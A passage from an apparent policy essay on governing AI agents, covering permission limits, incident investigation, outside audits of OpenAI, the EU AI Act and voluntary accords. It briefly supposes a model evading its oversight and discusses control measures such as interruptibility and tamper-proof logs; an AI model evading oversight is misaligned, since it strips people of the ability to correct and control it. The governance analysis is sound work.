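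Tight limits also make an agent less useful. If the shop makes 150 genuine refunds a day and 2% exceed a $50 limit, a person has to approve three. If the shop lowers the limit to $20 and 40% of refunds exceed it, that person has to approve 60, nearly all of them correct, and may stop reading them carefully. An agent that maintains a company's servers needs permission to delete things, so backups may protect the company better than a prohibition would. Payment limits also don't prevent an agent from giving a customer dangerous advice. If a model might evade its oversight, the assurance argument needs more than such limits.

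The Singapore Consensus includes several of these ideas among its ten principles for managing agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task needs) and interruptibility (ensuring that people can stop it). According to the Consensus, the principles vary in maturity, and practices for groups of interacting agents are among the least settled.

The last option is to borrow only incident investigation, compulsory reporting and outside audit. Rushby gave more weight to learning from accidents than to any other explanation of aviation's record, and learning from accidents requires neither a complete specification nor a stable product. Investigators of agent failures would have an advantage over those in aviation, because they can restart the same model from the moment before the failure and run it a thousand times to see how often it goes wrong and what changes the result.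 OpenAI's September guidelines include such experiments, tamper-proof records of agent activity, and publication of the findings. A legal duty would extend these practices to companies that would prefer not to disclose their failures.

Outside audit has begun on a small scale. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study AI models. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of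 the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI also chose its own assessors, an arrangement similar to the one Anderson criticised in the Common Criteria. Apollo may say when it could not check a claim, which is a partial safeguard.

Learning from accidents works only if the early ones are survivable. It suits errors such as mistaken refunds and wrongly deleted files, which are frequent and do limited damage. For a harm that must never happen even once, investigation comes too late, so regulators would need limits on agents or model-level assurance beforehand.

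### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a regime. It bans some practices and puts most of its duties on high-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement. Makers of high-risk systems must assess whether their systems conform to the Act, provide for human oversight and keep detailed documentation before sale. General-purpose models have separate duties, which are stricter above a threshold of computing power used in training. The Act therefore combines the first two options. An agent that handles refunds would usually fall outside the high-risk group, but would probably fall inside it if a company used it to choose between job applicants.

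*Bounding the Black Box* cites legal scholars who criticise the Act because most providers certify themselves. The high-risk duties are also not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

The US Congress had passed no binding general law on AI by early 2026, so states have acted first. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages catastrophic risks under California's frontier model law and the EU's rules. Illinois has an audit law. An audit can show whether a developer does what it claims, but it does not by itself set a reliability level the product must reach.

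On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its four outside assessors as fulfilling it. But it is voluntary, carries no penalties, and nobody can enforce it in court, so it can't bind a reluctant company.

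Some developers now ask for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's support for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. OpenAI says that pausing the training of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that common standards would remove this disadvantage for more careful firms. Anderson described the same problem in software security. A company may want rules that suit it, but this economic argument is plausible.

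Some evidence also suggests that customers exert some pressure on developers. The Singapore Consensus reports that doubts about agents' reliability and security are holding back their adoption, as people who trust the market would expect. But it also concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to use them.

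Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body for frontier AI by early 2027, according to thezvi. Manufacturers also help write aviation standards, but the FAA decides whether meeting a standard is enough. OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds leaves open who would enforce them.
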